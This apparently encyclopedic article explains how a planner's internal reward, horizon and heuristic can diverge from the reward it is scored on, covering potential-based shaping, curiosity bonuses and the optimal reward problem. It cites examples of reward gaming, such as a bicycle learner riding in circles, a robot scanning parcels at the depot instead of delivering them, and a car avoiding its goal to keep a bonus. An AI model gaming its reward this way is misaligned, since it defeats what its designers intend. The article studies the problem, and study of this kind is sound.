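# When a planner's internal reward differs from the reward it is scored on

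## What a planner maximises and what it is scored on

In artificial intelligence, a planner is a system that chooses what to do by predicting the results of possible courses of action, scoring them and comparing the scores before it acts. Chess programs choose moves this way, and navigation software chooses roads. Many robots plan the next stretch of arm movement this way several times a second.

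The score a planner gives its own plans often differs from the score people later give its behaviour. A chess program may rank positions by counting pieces, while the tournament counts only wins and draws. The difference is harmless if the planner does the same thing either way. Engineers also build it in on purpose, because a planner with little computing time may get better results by pursuing a well-chosen substitute than by pursuing the real measure. In other cases the difference does harm, and a planner that searches harder gets worse results. Most of the vocabulary for distinguishing these cases comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system improves its behaviour from a numerical reward instead of from examples of right answers.

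### Markov decision processes

The usual mathematical model of acting step by step under uncertainty is the Markov decision process, which came out of operations research in the 1950s. It consists of:

- states, the situations the world can be in (for a warehouse robot, where it stands and what it carries)
- actions, the things the planner can do in each state
- transitions, which give the probability $T(s'|s,a)$ that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$
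- a reward $R(s,a)$, a number attached to taking action $a$ in state $s$
- a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1, which makes later rewards count for less

"Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action. The state therefore has to include anything about the past that still matters.

The return is the discounted sum of the rewards from some moment onwards, $r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots$, where $\gamma$ is the discount factor. A reward of 1 that comes ten steps from now adds about 0.35 to the return if $\gamma$ is 0.9 and about 0.90 if $\gamma$ is 0.99, so a discount factor closer to 1 gives more weight to distant rewards.

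A policy $\pi$ is a rule that picks an action in every state. Its value function $V^\pi(s)$ gives the average return from starting in state $s$ and following the policy from there on. Values of neighbouring states hang together:

$$V^\pi(s) = R(s,\pi(s)) + \gamma \sum_{s'} T(s'|s,\pi(s))\, V^\pi(s')$$

The value of a state is the reward now plus the discounted average value of the next state. An optimal policy, $\pi^*$, has a value at least as high as any other policy's in every state.

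### Looking ahead, and where to stop

In a small problem a computer can go through all the states and find an optimal policy exactly. Large problems rule this out, and a planner then usually looks ahead only from the state it is in. Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010), in *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, write the score that a lookahead of depth $d$ gives to an action as

$$Q_d(s,a) = \sum_{s'} T(s'|s,a)\left[R(s,a,s') + \gamma \max_{a'} Q_{d-1}(s',a')\right], \qquad Q_0 = 0$$

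The reward here may also depend on the state that follows. The planner simulates taking the action, adds the reward to the score of the best action available afterwards, and repeats this until it is $d$ steps deep. The number of possible action sequences grows quickly with depth, and four possible actions at each of ten steps make more than a million.

The lookahead has to stop somewhere, and with $Q_0 = 0$ everything beyond that point counts for nothing. If the only reward is five steps away and the planner looks three steps ahead, every action scores zero and the planner has no basis for choosing between them. The standard remedy is to replace the steps the planner did not look at with a heuristic value, an estimate $h(s)$ of how good a state is. Claude Shannon suggested in 1950 that a computer could play chess with such an evaluation function, and a crude one adds up the pieces on the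 board. One step of lookahead would be enough if the heuristic value were perfect, and a planner with a perfect model that searched to the end of the game would not need a heuristic value at all. Real planners fall between these extremes, and their choices can depend almost entirely on the estimate. The planner in *VPFlow* (2026), for example, gives every imagined step the same reward of −1. Over a fixed number of steps that total is the same for all candidates, and at one setting of the scoring rule the ranking then depends entirely on the predicted value of the last state.

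Many current planners sample whole action sequences instead of building a tree. In the cross-entropy method, the planner draws a few hundred random sequences, scores each one, keeps the best few dozen, draws new sequences that resemble those, and repeats the process. Both tree-building and sampling planners commonly carry out only the beginning of the best plan, then replan from the new state.

### Three levels

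The reward that a planner adds up over imagined futures is its internal reward, $R_I$. The whole quantity that it maximises is its internal objective. This takes in the internal reward, the heuristic value $h$, the planner's own discount factor $\gamma_I$ and its horizon $H$, the number of steps it looks ahead:

$$J_I = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{H-1} \gamma_I^t\, R_I(s_t,a_t) + \gamma_I^H\, h(s_H)\right]$$

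The $\mathbb{E}$ denotes an average over the futures that the planner's model predicts.

The evaluation reward, $R_E$, is the reward an outside evaluator uses to score the planner's actual behaviour. It has its own discount factor, $\gamma_E$, and often a longer horizon than the planner's. The planner's objective can therefore differ from the evaluator's even when their rewards are the same. For example, a planner that adds up rewards over ten minutes has a different objective from an evaluator who adds up the same rewards over an hour.

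Planning loss is the evaluation reward lost by following the planner's choice instead of the best policy. Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues (2015), in *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy*, give the formal definition, which takes the state where the shortfall is largest:

$$\text{planning loss} = \max_s \left[V_E^{\pi^*}(s) - V_E^{\pi_I}(s)\right]$$

Here $\pi^*$ is the best policy under the evaluation reward and $\pi_I$ is the policy the planner produces. Both values refer to the true environment and use the evaluation discount factor, whatever model and discount factor the planner used. Jiang and colleagues considered the narrower case where the planner pursues the same reward with an imperfect model and a smaller discount factor, but the definition also applies when the rewards differ. The loss depends only on how the planner acts, however high its internal score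 $J_I$ is.

Behind the evaluation reward stands the intended goal, what the designer actually wants. The evaluation reward may capture only part of it. Some of this is haste or oversight, but there is also a limit on what a reward can express at all. Richard Sutton's reward hypothesis holds that everything we mean by goals and purposes comes down to maximising the expected sum of a reward. Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, worked out exactly what that requires. They treat a goal as a set of preferences between gambles, where the prizes are histories, that is, sequences of observations and actions. A reward that depends only on the latest step, together with a discount factor that may vary from step to step, can represent those preferences if and only if they satisfy five axioms. Four of them are the classic axioms of expected utility theory:

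- completeness: any two gambles can be compared
- transitivity: no preference runs in a circle
- independence: mixing the same third gamble into both options leaves the preference between them as it was
- continuity: for any middling outcome, some gamble between a better and a worse one is equally good

The fifth concerns time. Adding the same event to the start of two histories may shrink the difference in value between them, but only by a factor that depends on that event.

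Ordinary goals can break these rules. Bowling and colleagues show that a goal with a limit on some average quantity can violate independence. Suppose a courier firm wants to make as many deliveries as possible while using at most 10 units of energy per run on average. Plan A delivers 5 parcels for 10 units and plan B delivers 6 for 12, so the firm must prefer A because B exceeds the limit. Now suppose a coin toss before each run decides between the chosen plan and a frugal plan C, which delivers 3 parcels for 6 units. Mixing A with C averages 4 parcels for 8 units, and mixing B with C averages 4.5 parcels for 9. Both mixtures are within the limit, so the firm now prefers the one with B. No reward of this kind reproduces those preferences exactly, so any that a designer writes down is an approximation. The designer may also care about things that the planner's sensors never detect. Bowling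 and colleagues allow for this by defining the designer's preferences over the designer's own observations.

There are two gaps, one between the internal objective and the evaluation reward, and one between the evaluation reward and the intended goal. Planning loss measures only the first. A planner with zero planning loss does as well as possible on the evaluation reward, even where that reward differs from the intended goal.

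### A delivery robot

In this invented example, a company scores its delivery robot on how many parcels it delivers in an hour. The robot plans only ten minutes ahead, and its internal reward is how many hundreds of metres closer it gets to the nearest address. That address is a farmhouse 900 metres up the main road. The robot compares three plans.

| Plan | Internal score (distance closed in ten minutes) | Evaluation score (parcels in the hour) |
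|---|---|---|
| Go straight to the farmhouse | 9 | 3 |
| Turn off at 700 metres for a block of flats | 7 | 6 |
| Turn off at 400 metres for a terraced street | 4 | 5 |

It picks the farmhouse and delivers 3 parcels. Picking the flats would have delivered 6, so if these are the only available plans, the planning loss from this starting point is 3 parcels.

The 9 and the 3 are in different units, so subtracting one from the other is meaningless. All that matters about the internal scores is which plan scores highest. If the scores had been 70, 900 and 4, the robot would have gone to the flats and lost nothing, even though those scores look nothing like the parcel counts. Instead, the internal objective ranks the worst plan first. Choosing at random would have delivered about 4.7 parcels on average, and a less thorough search that missed the farmhouse would have delivered 6.

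The short horizon could have caused the robot's bad choice even without the odd internal reward. Suppose the robot counted parcels, just as the company does, and that after ten minutes only the farmhouse plan has delivered one. The scores are then 1, 0 and 0, and the robot still goes to the farmhouse. Adding a good heuristic value for the remaining fifty minutes (2, 6 and 5 parcels still to come) changes the scores to 3, 6 and 5, so the flats plan scores highest.

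Even then, the company may not get what it wants. If the goal is for customers to receive their parcels intact, a robot that plans perfectly to maximise parcels per hour may still throw them over garden fences to save time.

### Where the gap comes from

Some differences between what a planner maximises and what it is scored on are deliberate. Sorg and colleagues use separate symbols for the designer's reward and the agent's internal reward because a planner with limited powers may serve the designer better with a reward of its own. Limits on computation create other differences, even when nobody has chosen a different goal. The planner has to stop looking ahead at some point and estimate the remaining value with a heuristic, which is inaccurate. It may also use a lower discount factor than the one used for evaluation, since this reduces the computation needed. Jiang and colleagues treat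 the planner's discount factor as a setting of the planning algorithm, while the evaluation discount factor is a fixed part of the problem.

A third source is the learned scorer, a model that learns to assign the internal reward or value to a plan, an action or an answer. Engineers use one when nobody can write the reward as a formula, as with the robots in *Goodhart in the Planner* (2026), whose rewards come from human preferences. The scorer is trained on a limited set of examples, and a search can produce plans unlike any of them.

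Training can also produce the planner itself. If a system is rewarded for its results and learns to plan during training, nobody has written down its internal objective, and nothing guarantees that this objective matches the training reward. Similarly, natural selection favours animals that leave offspring, but animals cannot observe their own evolutionary fitness. They instead pursue things like sweet tastes, which used to go along with fitness fairly reliably.

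### Telling it apart from other faults

A planner can do badly for reasons that have little to do with its internal objective, and planning loss alone does not show the cause.

A planner can score badly because its model of the world is wrong. Suppose the delivery robot has the company's own objective, parcels delivered over the full hour, but its map shows a bridge that has since closed. It predicts 6 deliveries, reaches the river, turns back and delivers 2. Correcting the map removes the loss. A better map would have changed nothing for the farmhouse robot, which got exactly where it predicted it would. Comparing the predicted future with what happened is therefore a quick way to tell a wrong model from a wrong objective. If the future came out as predicted and still scored badly, the objective is the likely fault.

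The more thorough test holds one part fixed and swaps the other. Singh (2026), in *The Objective Is the Bottleneck*, did this with a planner in TwoRoom, a simulated arena of two rooms joined by a door. The planner used a learned world model, a neural network that turns camera images into lists of numbers (embeddings) and predicts how each action changes them. The planner scored a plan by the squared distance between the embedding of the predicted end state and the embedding of a picture of the goal. It reached 47 of 50 goals that were 25 steps away, but only 13 of 50 that were 100 steps away.

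The problem was the planner's internal score, not the model. Singh found that the model predicted well even far ahead, where predictions usually get worse. Its error 75 steps ahead was only 19% of the error from assuming that nothing moves, and the planner never looked further than 25 steps. The score was the distance between embeddings, which rose with real distance only at short range, levelled off at about 80 arena units and fell again beyond about 120, so the robot could improve its score by moving away from the goal. Singh then kept the model unchanged and replaced the score with an estimate of how many steps apart two views are, learned from recorded episodes. With this score, the planner reached 49 of 50 distant goals. It reached 44 when the score was instead the straight-line distance between positions read off from the embeddings, which measured distance in space more accurately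 but did not account for the wall.

This result separates the effect of the objective from that of the model very clearly, though it comes from one very simple environment and from models trained once each. Singh's follow-up also shows that faults in the two can make each other worse. On another set of model weights, with less accurate predictions, the learned estimate raised success only from 7 of 50 to 17, while the cruder straight-line distance reached 35. Singh's explanation is that the predictions drifted into states unlike the data used to learn the estimate, which made its scores unreliable there, even if they were sound on real states.

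A planner can also score badly because its search fails to find the maximum. Suppose the robot has the right objective and the right map but tries only a handful of the thousands of possible routes, and the best one is not among them. More search would help. If the problem is small enough, we can test for this failure by computing the true maximum of the internal objective and checking whether the planner found it. *Stochasticity Is Not the Hard Part* (2026) reports such a check for planners that decide in what order to teach skills that build on one another. The exact planner matched the true optimum of its internal cost on every target. It still did worse than a simple greedy planner when the outside evaluator used a different objective, but had zero regret when the two objectives coincided. The search was therefore not at fault. The check does not cleanly separate the effect of the objective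 from that of the model, because the planner's costs came from its own approximate model of the learner, which differed from the evaluator's.

The evidence often doesn't settle why a planner failed. In *When More Planning Hurts*, Chen (2026) studied a simulated task in which a pusher has to move a block to match a goal picture. Chen replayed the same first ten commands, then gave the planner 4, 8 or 12 rounds of improvement for its next plan only. It succeeded in 9, 8 and 7 out of 16 runs respectively. In one of the affected runs, 4 rounds found a plan with an internal cost of 19.7 that led to success, while 8 rounds found one with a cost of 10.3 that led to failure. The longer search worked as intended, since it found the lower cost, but Chen leaves the cause of the failure open. The predictions may have been wrong, the cost may have measured the wrong thing, or later decisions may have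 spoiled a decent plan. All the changes in outcome also came from one scene out of eight, so the study illustrates the problem well but is weak evidence for how common it is.

The remaining fault is a badly written evaluation reward. Suppose the company counts a parcel as delivered when the robot scans it, and the robot's internal objective is that same count over the full hour. With a perfect map and an exhaustive search, the robot scans the whole load at the depot gate, before delivering any of it. Planning loss is zero, and the tests above find nothing wrong. The only way to catch this fault is to look at the behaviour that scores best and ask the company whether it wanted that. Changing the planner's objective would help only if it happened to make the robot worse at earning its score.

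## Internal rewards that leave the best plan unchanged

An internal reward can differ greatly from the evaluation reward without lowering the planner's score, as long as the same policies are best under both. Doubling every reward, for example, doesn't change which policies are best. In 1999 Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell proved that the same is true of a much larger family of changes. They were studying reward shaping, which adds extra rewards to guide a system that would otherwise get feedback too rarely to learn much.

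### The bicycle that rode in circles

Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, trained a system to balance a bicycle and ride it to a goal. In their first experiments they rewarded it for riding towards the goal but did not punish it for riding away. It rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around the starting point, because it earned a reward on the part of each circle that led towards the goal without being punished for the rest.

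*Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Klassen, 2016) reduces the problem to four places in a row, with the goal at the far end. Each step loses 1, reaching the goal earns 100, and there is no discounting. If every step towards the goal also earns a bonus of 3, a step forward earns 2 and a step back loses 1, so going forward and back gains 1. Repeating this forever earns more than the 100 for reaching the goal. Subtracting 3 for every step back fixes this, because going forward and back then loses 2, as it did without the bonus.

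To do this in general, attach a number $\Phi(s)$, called a potential, to every state. The bonus for moving from $s$ to $s'$ is

$$F(s,s') = \gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

and the internal reward is the evaluation reward plus $F$. The $\gamma$ keeps the books balanced when later rewards count for less. Take two states with $\Phi(A)=0$ and $\Phi(B)=1$. Moving from A to B earns a bonus of $\gamma$. Moving back earns −1, but one step later, so it counts as $-\gamma$. The loop earns $\gamma - \gamma = 0$, whereas a bonus paid only for progress would have left a profit of $\gamma$ every time round.

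### Why every optimal policy survives

The theorem of Ng, Harada and Russell is that adding $\gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$ to the reward, for any function $\Phi$ of the state, leaves the set of optimal policies as it was. To see why, add up the shaped rewards over the first $N$ steps of any path:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{N-1}\gamma^t\left[R_t + \gamma\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)\right] = \sum_{t=0}^{N-1}\gamma^t R_t + \gamma^N\Phi(s_N) - \Phi(s_0)$$

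Each state between the first and the last adds its potential on arrival and subtracts it on departure, so these terms cancel. If $\gamma$ is below 1 and $\Phi$ is bounded, $\gamma^N\Phi(s_N)$ shrinks to zero as the path gets longer. That leaves only $-\Phi(s_0)$, which depends only on the starting state, so no action can change it.

The value of any policy from state $s$, averaged over possible futures, therefore drops by exactly $\Phi(s)$. Since this drop is the same for every policy, the order of the policies and the gaps between their values stay the same. A policy that is nearly optimal for the shaped reward is equally close to optimal for the evaluation reward. Without discounting, the argument requires every policy to eventually reach a final state whose potential is zero.

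Ng and colleagues also proved a converse, that any bonus on transitions without this form makes the wrong policy optimal in some environment with the same states and actions. Such a bonus can still be harmless in the designer's own environment, but it is not guaranteed to be. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) extends the theorem to describe all the reward changes that leave the optimal policies unchanged.

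The theorem allows any potential, but the ideal choice is the optimal value function. The shaped reward of an action is then zero on average if the action is optimal and negative if it isn't, so a planner that looks only one step ahead acts optimally. Designers don't have this function, but they can often guess at it. Klassen describes a grid world where each step has a reward of -1 and a step towards the goal makes about 0.8 units of progress on average, because moves sometimes go astray. A reasonable potential is then the negative of the distance to the goal divided by 0.8.

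### A leaf heuristic is a potential in disguise

The guess plays the same role as the heuristic value that a planner puts at the end of its lookahead. Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2011), in *Optimal Rewards versus Leaf-Evaluation Heuristics in Planning Agents*, proved that the two are effectively the same thing. Suppose a planner looks $H$ steps ahead and adds a heuristic value $h(s_H)$ at the leaves, the states where its lookahead tree stops. Now remove the heuristic and use $h$ as a potential instead. By the sum above, with $H$ in place of $N$, the planner's score for a path becomes

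$$\sum_{t=0}^{H-1}\gamma^t R_t + \gamma^H h(s_H) - h(s_0)$$

The first two terms add up to the plan's score with the leaf heuristic. The third depends only on the starting state, which all the plans share. Every leaf heuristic therefore corresponds to a potential-based reward that ranks the plans identically, and vice versa.

The delivery robot from the previous section scored the farmhouse, the flats and the terraced street at 3, 6 and 5 when it included an estimate of the parcels still to come. Suppose the estimate at the depot is 6. If the robot instead earns the change in its estimate at every step, on top of the parcels delivered, the totals are −3, 0 and −1. Each score is 6 lower, so the flats still score highest.

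Identical rankings don't guarantee identical behaviour. The two scores differ by a constant only at the end of the path, so a planner that discards plans early based on their running totals could discard different ones. Sorg and colleagues note that behaviour is still equivalent for the planners they studied, including full lookahead and UCT, a widely used method that samples paths and concentrates on those that have gone well so far. They also show that less restricted rewards can beat every leaf heuristic, because such rewards can depend on the whole path.

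Wiewiora proved a similar equivalence for learning systems in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*. A learner with shaping makes the same updates as one without shaping that takes its initial action-value estimates from the potential. In both cases the potential acts as advice about states the learner has not yet explored.

### A planner that stops early

The theorem stops applying when the planner has a finite horizon, because the term $\gamma^H\Phi(s_H)$ then doesn't vanish. This term depends on where the plan ends, so it can change which plan scores highest, just as a leaf heuristic is meant to.

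Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, gives an example with two final states. Entering the first earns 0 and entering the second earns 100, but the potential is 1,000 at the first and 10 at the second. With shaping, the totals are $1000\gamma$ for the first and $100 + 10\gamma$ for the second, so the worse state has the higher total whenever $\gamma$ is above 10/99, or about 0.1.

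Grześ sets the potential to zero at whatever state a path ends in, which makes the leftover term zero and restores the original ranking. An earlier proposal, cancelling only the last step's bonus, isn't enough because the same problem can arise one step earlier. Grześ's method works well for a learner, which is guided by bonuses along the way that are offset at the end. It is much less useful for a planner that adds up complete paths, because zeroing the potential at the horizon removes the planner's leaf heuristic, so it chooses as it would without shaping. The planner can keep the heuristic only by giving up the guarantee that the ranking is unchanged.

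A longer horizon reduces the conflict. Shaping can reverse the order of two plans only if the rewards they collect within the horizon differ by less than $\gamma^H$ times the range of the potential. With a discount factor of 0.9 and a potential that ranges over 10 units, this limit is about 3.5 units at ten steps but only 0.05 at fifty. A reversal can compensate for a short horizon if the potential is a good estimate of the value still to come, but a bad estimate can lead to a worse plan, as in Grześ's example.

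The planner in *VPFlow* uses this identity with a learned potential, an estimate $V$ of how close each imagined state is to the goal. At each imagined step it computes the shaped reward $\delta = r + \gamma V(s') - V(s)$, and it scores a plan by

$$A = \sum_{k=0}^{H-1}(\gamma\lambda)^k\,\delta_k$$

where $\lambda$ is a setting between 0 and 1. At $\lambda = 1$ the sum telescopes into the rewards over $H$ steps, plus $\gamma^H V$ at the last state, minus $V$ at the first. This holds however inaccurate $V$ is, though the quality of the plans still depends on its accuracy.

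When $\lambda$ is below 1, the cancellation fails because the sum discounts by $\gamma\lambda$ while the bonus inside it uses $\gamma$. The value of each intermediate state then keeps a weight of $\gamma(1-\lambda)(\gamma\lambda)^{k-1}$, where $k$ is the state's position in the path. Two plans with the same rewards and the same last state can therefore get different scores if they pass through different states. Hu and Xu, who built the system, tried values of $\lambda$ from 0 to 1 on each dataset, and the planners behind their main results all used $\lambda = 1$.

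They also compared this score with two that don't telescope, the average value along the path and the highest value anywhere on it. On four groups of tasks with camera images, the telescoping score's success rate was 2.0 to 7.7 percentage points higher than that of the better alternative. All three scores used the same planning settings, which had probably been tuned for the telescoping one, so the comparison may somewhat overstate its advantage.

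### Bonuses for curiosity

So far the bonus has depended only on the present state and the next one. Many learning systems instead receive a bonus for exploring, which depends on everything they have seen before. A curiosity bonus, for example, may reward observations that the system failed to predict. This helps where real rewards are rare. In the "noisy TV" problem, however, a learner comes across a screen that flips between random channels. It can never predict the next picture, so it keeps receiving the bonus and stays in front of the screen. Better learning doesn't help, because watching the screen maximises the sum of the real reward and the bonus.

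Forbes, Gupta and colleagues (2024) extended the telescoping argument to such bonuses in *Potential-Based Reward Shaping For Intrinsic Motivation*. Their method adds the bonus as usual until the last step of an episode (one complete attempt at the task), then subtracts the total added so far, adjusted for discounting. This leaves the optimal policies unchanged as long as the bonus never depends on later actions, which is true of most curiosity bonuses, but it doesn't guarantee that the agent will find an optimal policy. In a small maze with a key and a locked door, an agent using the plain version of the method never learned the task at the strongest bonus setting. With a version that also subtracted the average bonus at each step, the agent learned the task in 1.26 million steps, compared with 6.07 million for the unmodified bonus, and its routes took about 51 steps instead of 62.

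The repair fails in long episodes because the final deduction has to be enormous to cancel the early bonuses after discounting. With a discount factor of 0.99 and an episode of 1,000 steps, a bonus of 1 at the start requires a deduction of about 23,000 at the end. Forbes, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping*, tried the method on Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game with very rare rewards, and the agent never scored a point. Fading the bonus out during training did no better in the end, because performance fell sharply as the bonus neared zero and did not recover.

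Their alternative corrects the bonus only when it would change the judgement of an action. The learner keeps separate estimates for the evaluation reward (E) and the bonus (I). Write $V$ for the value of following its current policy and $Q$ for the value of taking some action first and then following that policy. For a bonus $F$, the quantity

$$\Omega = V_E - Q_E + V_I - \gamma V_I(s') - F$$

is the correction that would make the action exactly as attractive as the current policy once both rewards count. If the action is worse than the policy on the evaluation reward but the bonus makes it look as good or better, the method lowers the bonus to just below that level. If the action is at least as good but the bonus makes it look worse, the method raises the bonus to that level. Otherwise it leaves the bonus alone. Unlike in potential-based shaping, the total bonus can still depend on what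 the learner does.

The proof that this keeps the optimal policies requires accurate value estimates and a learner that never settles on a policy when changing one action in one state would be clearly better. Estimates are poor early in training, so Forbes, Wang and colleagues also tested a version that phases the correction in gradually. In Montezuma's Revenge, all their versions beat the earlier repairs. The gradual version also beat the uncorrected curiosity bonus, with a p-value of 0.038 over 20 runs of each. The evidence that it beats the uncorrected bonus is modest and comes from a single game, though the advantage over the earlier repairs is much clearer.

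Lidayan, Dennis and Russell (2025), in *BAMDP Shaping*, make the potential a function of the learner's whole history. They treat learning itself as a Markov decision process whose state includes this history as well as the learner's physical situation. The potential can then measure how much the learner knows, and the bonus is $\gamma\phi(h_t) - \phi(h_{t-1})$, where $h_t$ is the history up to step $t$. They prove that a bonus is guaranteed to preserve the best way of learning if and only if it has this form.

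They tested this on a task with ten pulls and two slot-machine arms, one paying out 10% of the time and the other 90%. An outer training process improved the learner's strategy over many such tasks. The potential was the number of pulls on whichever arm had paid out first. Training found the best strategy sooner with the potential-based bonus than without a bonus. When the same count served directly as a reward, the learner stuck with the first arm to pay out, even when it was the 10% arm.

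Lidayan and colleagues need a stronger condition to preserve the best final policy than to preserve the best way of learning. The potential must be bounded and must never fall during training. Such a potential eventually stops rising by any noticeable amount, so the bonus becomes negligible. For any chosen margin, there is then a point in training after which every policy that is best for the shaped reward is within that margin of the best for the evaluation reward, though the theorem gives no bound on how long this takes. A noisy TV eventually stops attracting the learner if the potential is the learner's best prediction accuracy so far on a fixed set of examples, because watching random pictures can't raise that accuracy forever.

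Their experiment compares the main kinds of bonus on Mountain Car, a standard test problem. A car in a valley has to rock back and forth to build up enough speed to reach a flag on the hill, and each step gives a reward of −1. When the bonus was the car's distance from the bottom of the valley, the learner avoided the flag to keep collecting the bonus. Using that distance as an ordinary potential removed the incentive to avoid the flag but didn't speed up learning, possibly because the car lost its bonus each time it rolled back to gain speed. The best results came when the potential was the greatest distance reached so far in training, slightly smoothed. Rolling back then carried no penalty, and the learner reached the flag sooner than with no bonus.

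## Why a limited planner can score higher with a different reward

Potential-based bonuses leave the best policy unchanged, but that guarantee helps little if the planner can't find the best policy. A planner that looks too few steps ahead, or whose model leaves something out, may score higher with an internal reward that makes a different policy optimal. The designer can then tune the internal reward for the best results, just as they would tune the depth of lookahead.

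### The optimal reward problem

Sorg (2011), in *The Optimal Reward Problem*, writes this choice as

$$R_I^* = \arg\max_{R \in \mathcal{R}} \mathbb{E}\left[U_E(h) \mid h \sim M\langle G(R)\rangle\right]$$

Here $\mathcal{R}$ is the set of rewards the designer is willing to try, and $G(R)$ is the planner with $R$ as its internal reward. Running the planner in the environment $M$ produces a history $h$, and $U_E(h)$ is the evaluation reward accumulated over that history. The best internal reward is the candidate that leads this planner to earn the most evaluation reward on average. It depends on the planner as well as the task, so the best reward for three steps of lookahead may be a poor one for ten.

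The argument for using a different reward has four premises:

1. The designer cares only about the planner's behaviour, which the evaluation reward scores.
2. The internal reward affects that score only through the behaviour it produces.
3. When the planner pursues the evaluation reward itself, some limit keeps it from the best possible behaviour.
4. Some other reward in the set leads the same planner to behaviour that scores higher.

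If all four conditions hold, the designer should use the other reward. The first two are part of the set-up, and the third is true of almost any planner working on a large problem. The fourth is doubtful because, as Sorg points out, a planner that is bad at maximising one reward will generally be bad at maximising others too. If the evaluation reward is one of the candidates, the formula guarantees that the best candidate does at least as well, but not that it does better. The designer has to test that case by case.

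In 2010, Sorg and colleagues conjectured that the benefit of a different reward vanishes for an unbounded agent, and Sorg's thesis a year later states this as fact. It follows almost directly from their definition. An unbounded agent follows the best possible rule for choosing actions from histories. If that rule already earns the most evaluation reward any rule can earn, no change of reward can improve on it. Being unbounded requires much more than unlimited lookahead, because the agent must also make the best possible use of everything it has observed. A planner that looks infinitely far ahead with a faulty model is still bounded, and a different reward may still help it.

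The best internal reward can reverse the designer's preferences. Sorg's example is a simulated 6-by-6 grid with worms in one corner and fish in another. The designer's reward is 0.04 for eating a worm and 1 for eating a fish, but catching a fish requires carrying a worm across the grid without eating it. The system learns by trial and error and needs about 12,000 steps to learn to fish. Sorg searched for the best internal reward for lifetimes from 1,000 to 50,000 steps. For lifetimes of about 12,000 to 25,000 steps, the best reward strongly rewarded eating worms and punished eating fish, because the system could learn to fish but wouldn't have enough time left to make up for the worms it missed. For lifetimes of 26,000 steps or more, the best reward favoured fish and punished eating worms, which kept the system from eating its bait. With the designer's reward, fishing was worthwhile only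 in lifetimes of about 40,000 steps or more.

### Looking for worms in three corridors

Sorg and colleagues tested planners in a small foraging world. A simulated bird moves around a 3-by-3 grid in which walls separate three dead-end corridors. A worm lies at the end of one corridor, and when the bird eats it, a new worm appears at the end of a different corridor. The evaluation reward is 1 per worm eaten. The bird can see where the worm is, and it learns a model by counting what has followed each action in each state. Eight steps of lookahead are enough to reach the worm from anywhere. With fewer steps, the planner picks an action at random whenever the worm is out of range.

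The alternative internal rewards added a bonus for actions the bird had not taken recently:

$$R_I = \beta_E\,\phi_E + \beta_c\left(1 - \frac{1}{c}\right)$$

The feature $\phi_E$ is 1 when the bird has just eaten and 0 otherwise, and $c$ is the number of steps since the bird last took this action in this state. The term in brackets is 0 if that was one step ago, 0.5 if it was two steps ago and 0.9 if it was ten. The weights $\beta_E$ and $\beta_c$ set how much each part counts, and setting $\beta_E = 1$ and $\beta_c = 0$ gives the evaluation reward.

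Sorg and colleagues searched for the best weights at each planning depth from 0 to 9. At depth 0 the bird doesn't plan, so it moves at random whatever the reward. At depth 8 and above, the evaluation reward already produces optimal behaviour. At the depths in between, the recency bonus helped a great deal, because it led the bird to explore the corridors systematically until the worm was close enough for its planning to reach. In some cases a bird with the bonus did as well as one with the evaluation reward and two more steps of lookahead. With five possible actions, two more steps mean 25 times as many action sequences to consider.

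In a second experiment, they removed the limit on lookahead but let the bird see the worm only when both were on the same square. They ran each version for 200,000 steps and averaged the results over 200 trials.

| Version | Evaluation reward per step |
|---|---|
| Planner with the evaluation reward | 0.0000086 |
| Random actions | 0.0060 |
| Planner with the best internal reward | 0.0745 |
| Planner that keeps track of where the worm could be | 0.1153 |

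The planner with the evaluation reward did about 700 times worse than chance, eating worms at a rate of fewer than two per 200,000 steps. *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, by Singh, Lewis and colleagues, reports the same experiment over lifetimes of 10,000 steps. There, this planner ate 1.086 worms on average and the random one ate 60.51. So the planner with the evaluation reward typically finds one worm and then gets stuck.

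The bird gets stuck because its model treats the current observation as a complete description of the world. The observation includes the bird's position but not which corridors it has just checked. Suppose the bird finds its first worm at the end of the top corridor. The next worm appears in a different corridor and stays there until the bird eats it, so the top corridor will remain empty. But because the bird found a worm there once, the model's estimate from past visits is still a 1% chance of food after 99 return visits without any. Its estimate for the other two ends, where the bird has never found food, is zero, so the top corridor keeps the highest score. Looking further ahead can't help, because the planner already maximises the predicted reward correctly and the prediction is wrong. A bird that moves at random will eventually enter the right corridor.

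The best internal reward had a weight of 0.989 on recency and 0.147 on eating. The model's predictions were just as wrong as before, but the bonus for neglected actions outweighed them and sent the bird on to the other corridors. Without some reward for eating, the bird would have had no reason to eat a worm when it reached one.

The recency bonus depends on the bird's history, which the planner's state leaves out, so the new reward gives the planner a crude form of memory as well as a different goal. The comparison therefore doesn't isolate the effect of changing the goal. The planner that tracks the worm's possible locations uses that history properly and scores about 50% higher. Improving the state would therefore be the better fix where practical, with the bonus as a less demanding substitute.

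### Errors inside the search tree

If a planner's only problem is that its search stops too early, a perfect leaf heuristic fixes it, and no internal reward can do better. But Sorg and colleagues showed in 2011 that unrestricted rewards can express preferences that no leaf heuristic can.

The proof uses two paths that start in state $A$, take the same two actions and end in state $D$, one through $B$ and the other through $C$. Neither earns any evaluation reward. A leaf heuristic adds $\gamma^2 h(D)$ to both scores, so the paths tie for any $h$. An internal reward of 1 for the step from $B$ to $D$ and 0 for the step from $C$ to $D$ gives the first path a score of $\gamma$ and the second a score of 0.

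The extra freedom is useful when a planner makes errors before it reaches the leaves. Sparse Sampling, for example, samples only a few possible next states for each action, so its scores are noisy. At every level it passes the highest score up the tree. That score is often an overestimate, and the errors compound as the tree gets deeper. UCT scores an action by averaging over the paths it has sampled, including early ones in which it followed a good first move with bad ones, which distort its estimate of the first move.

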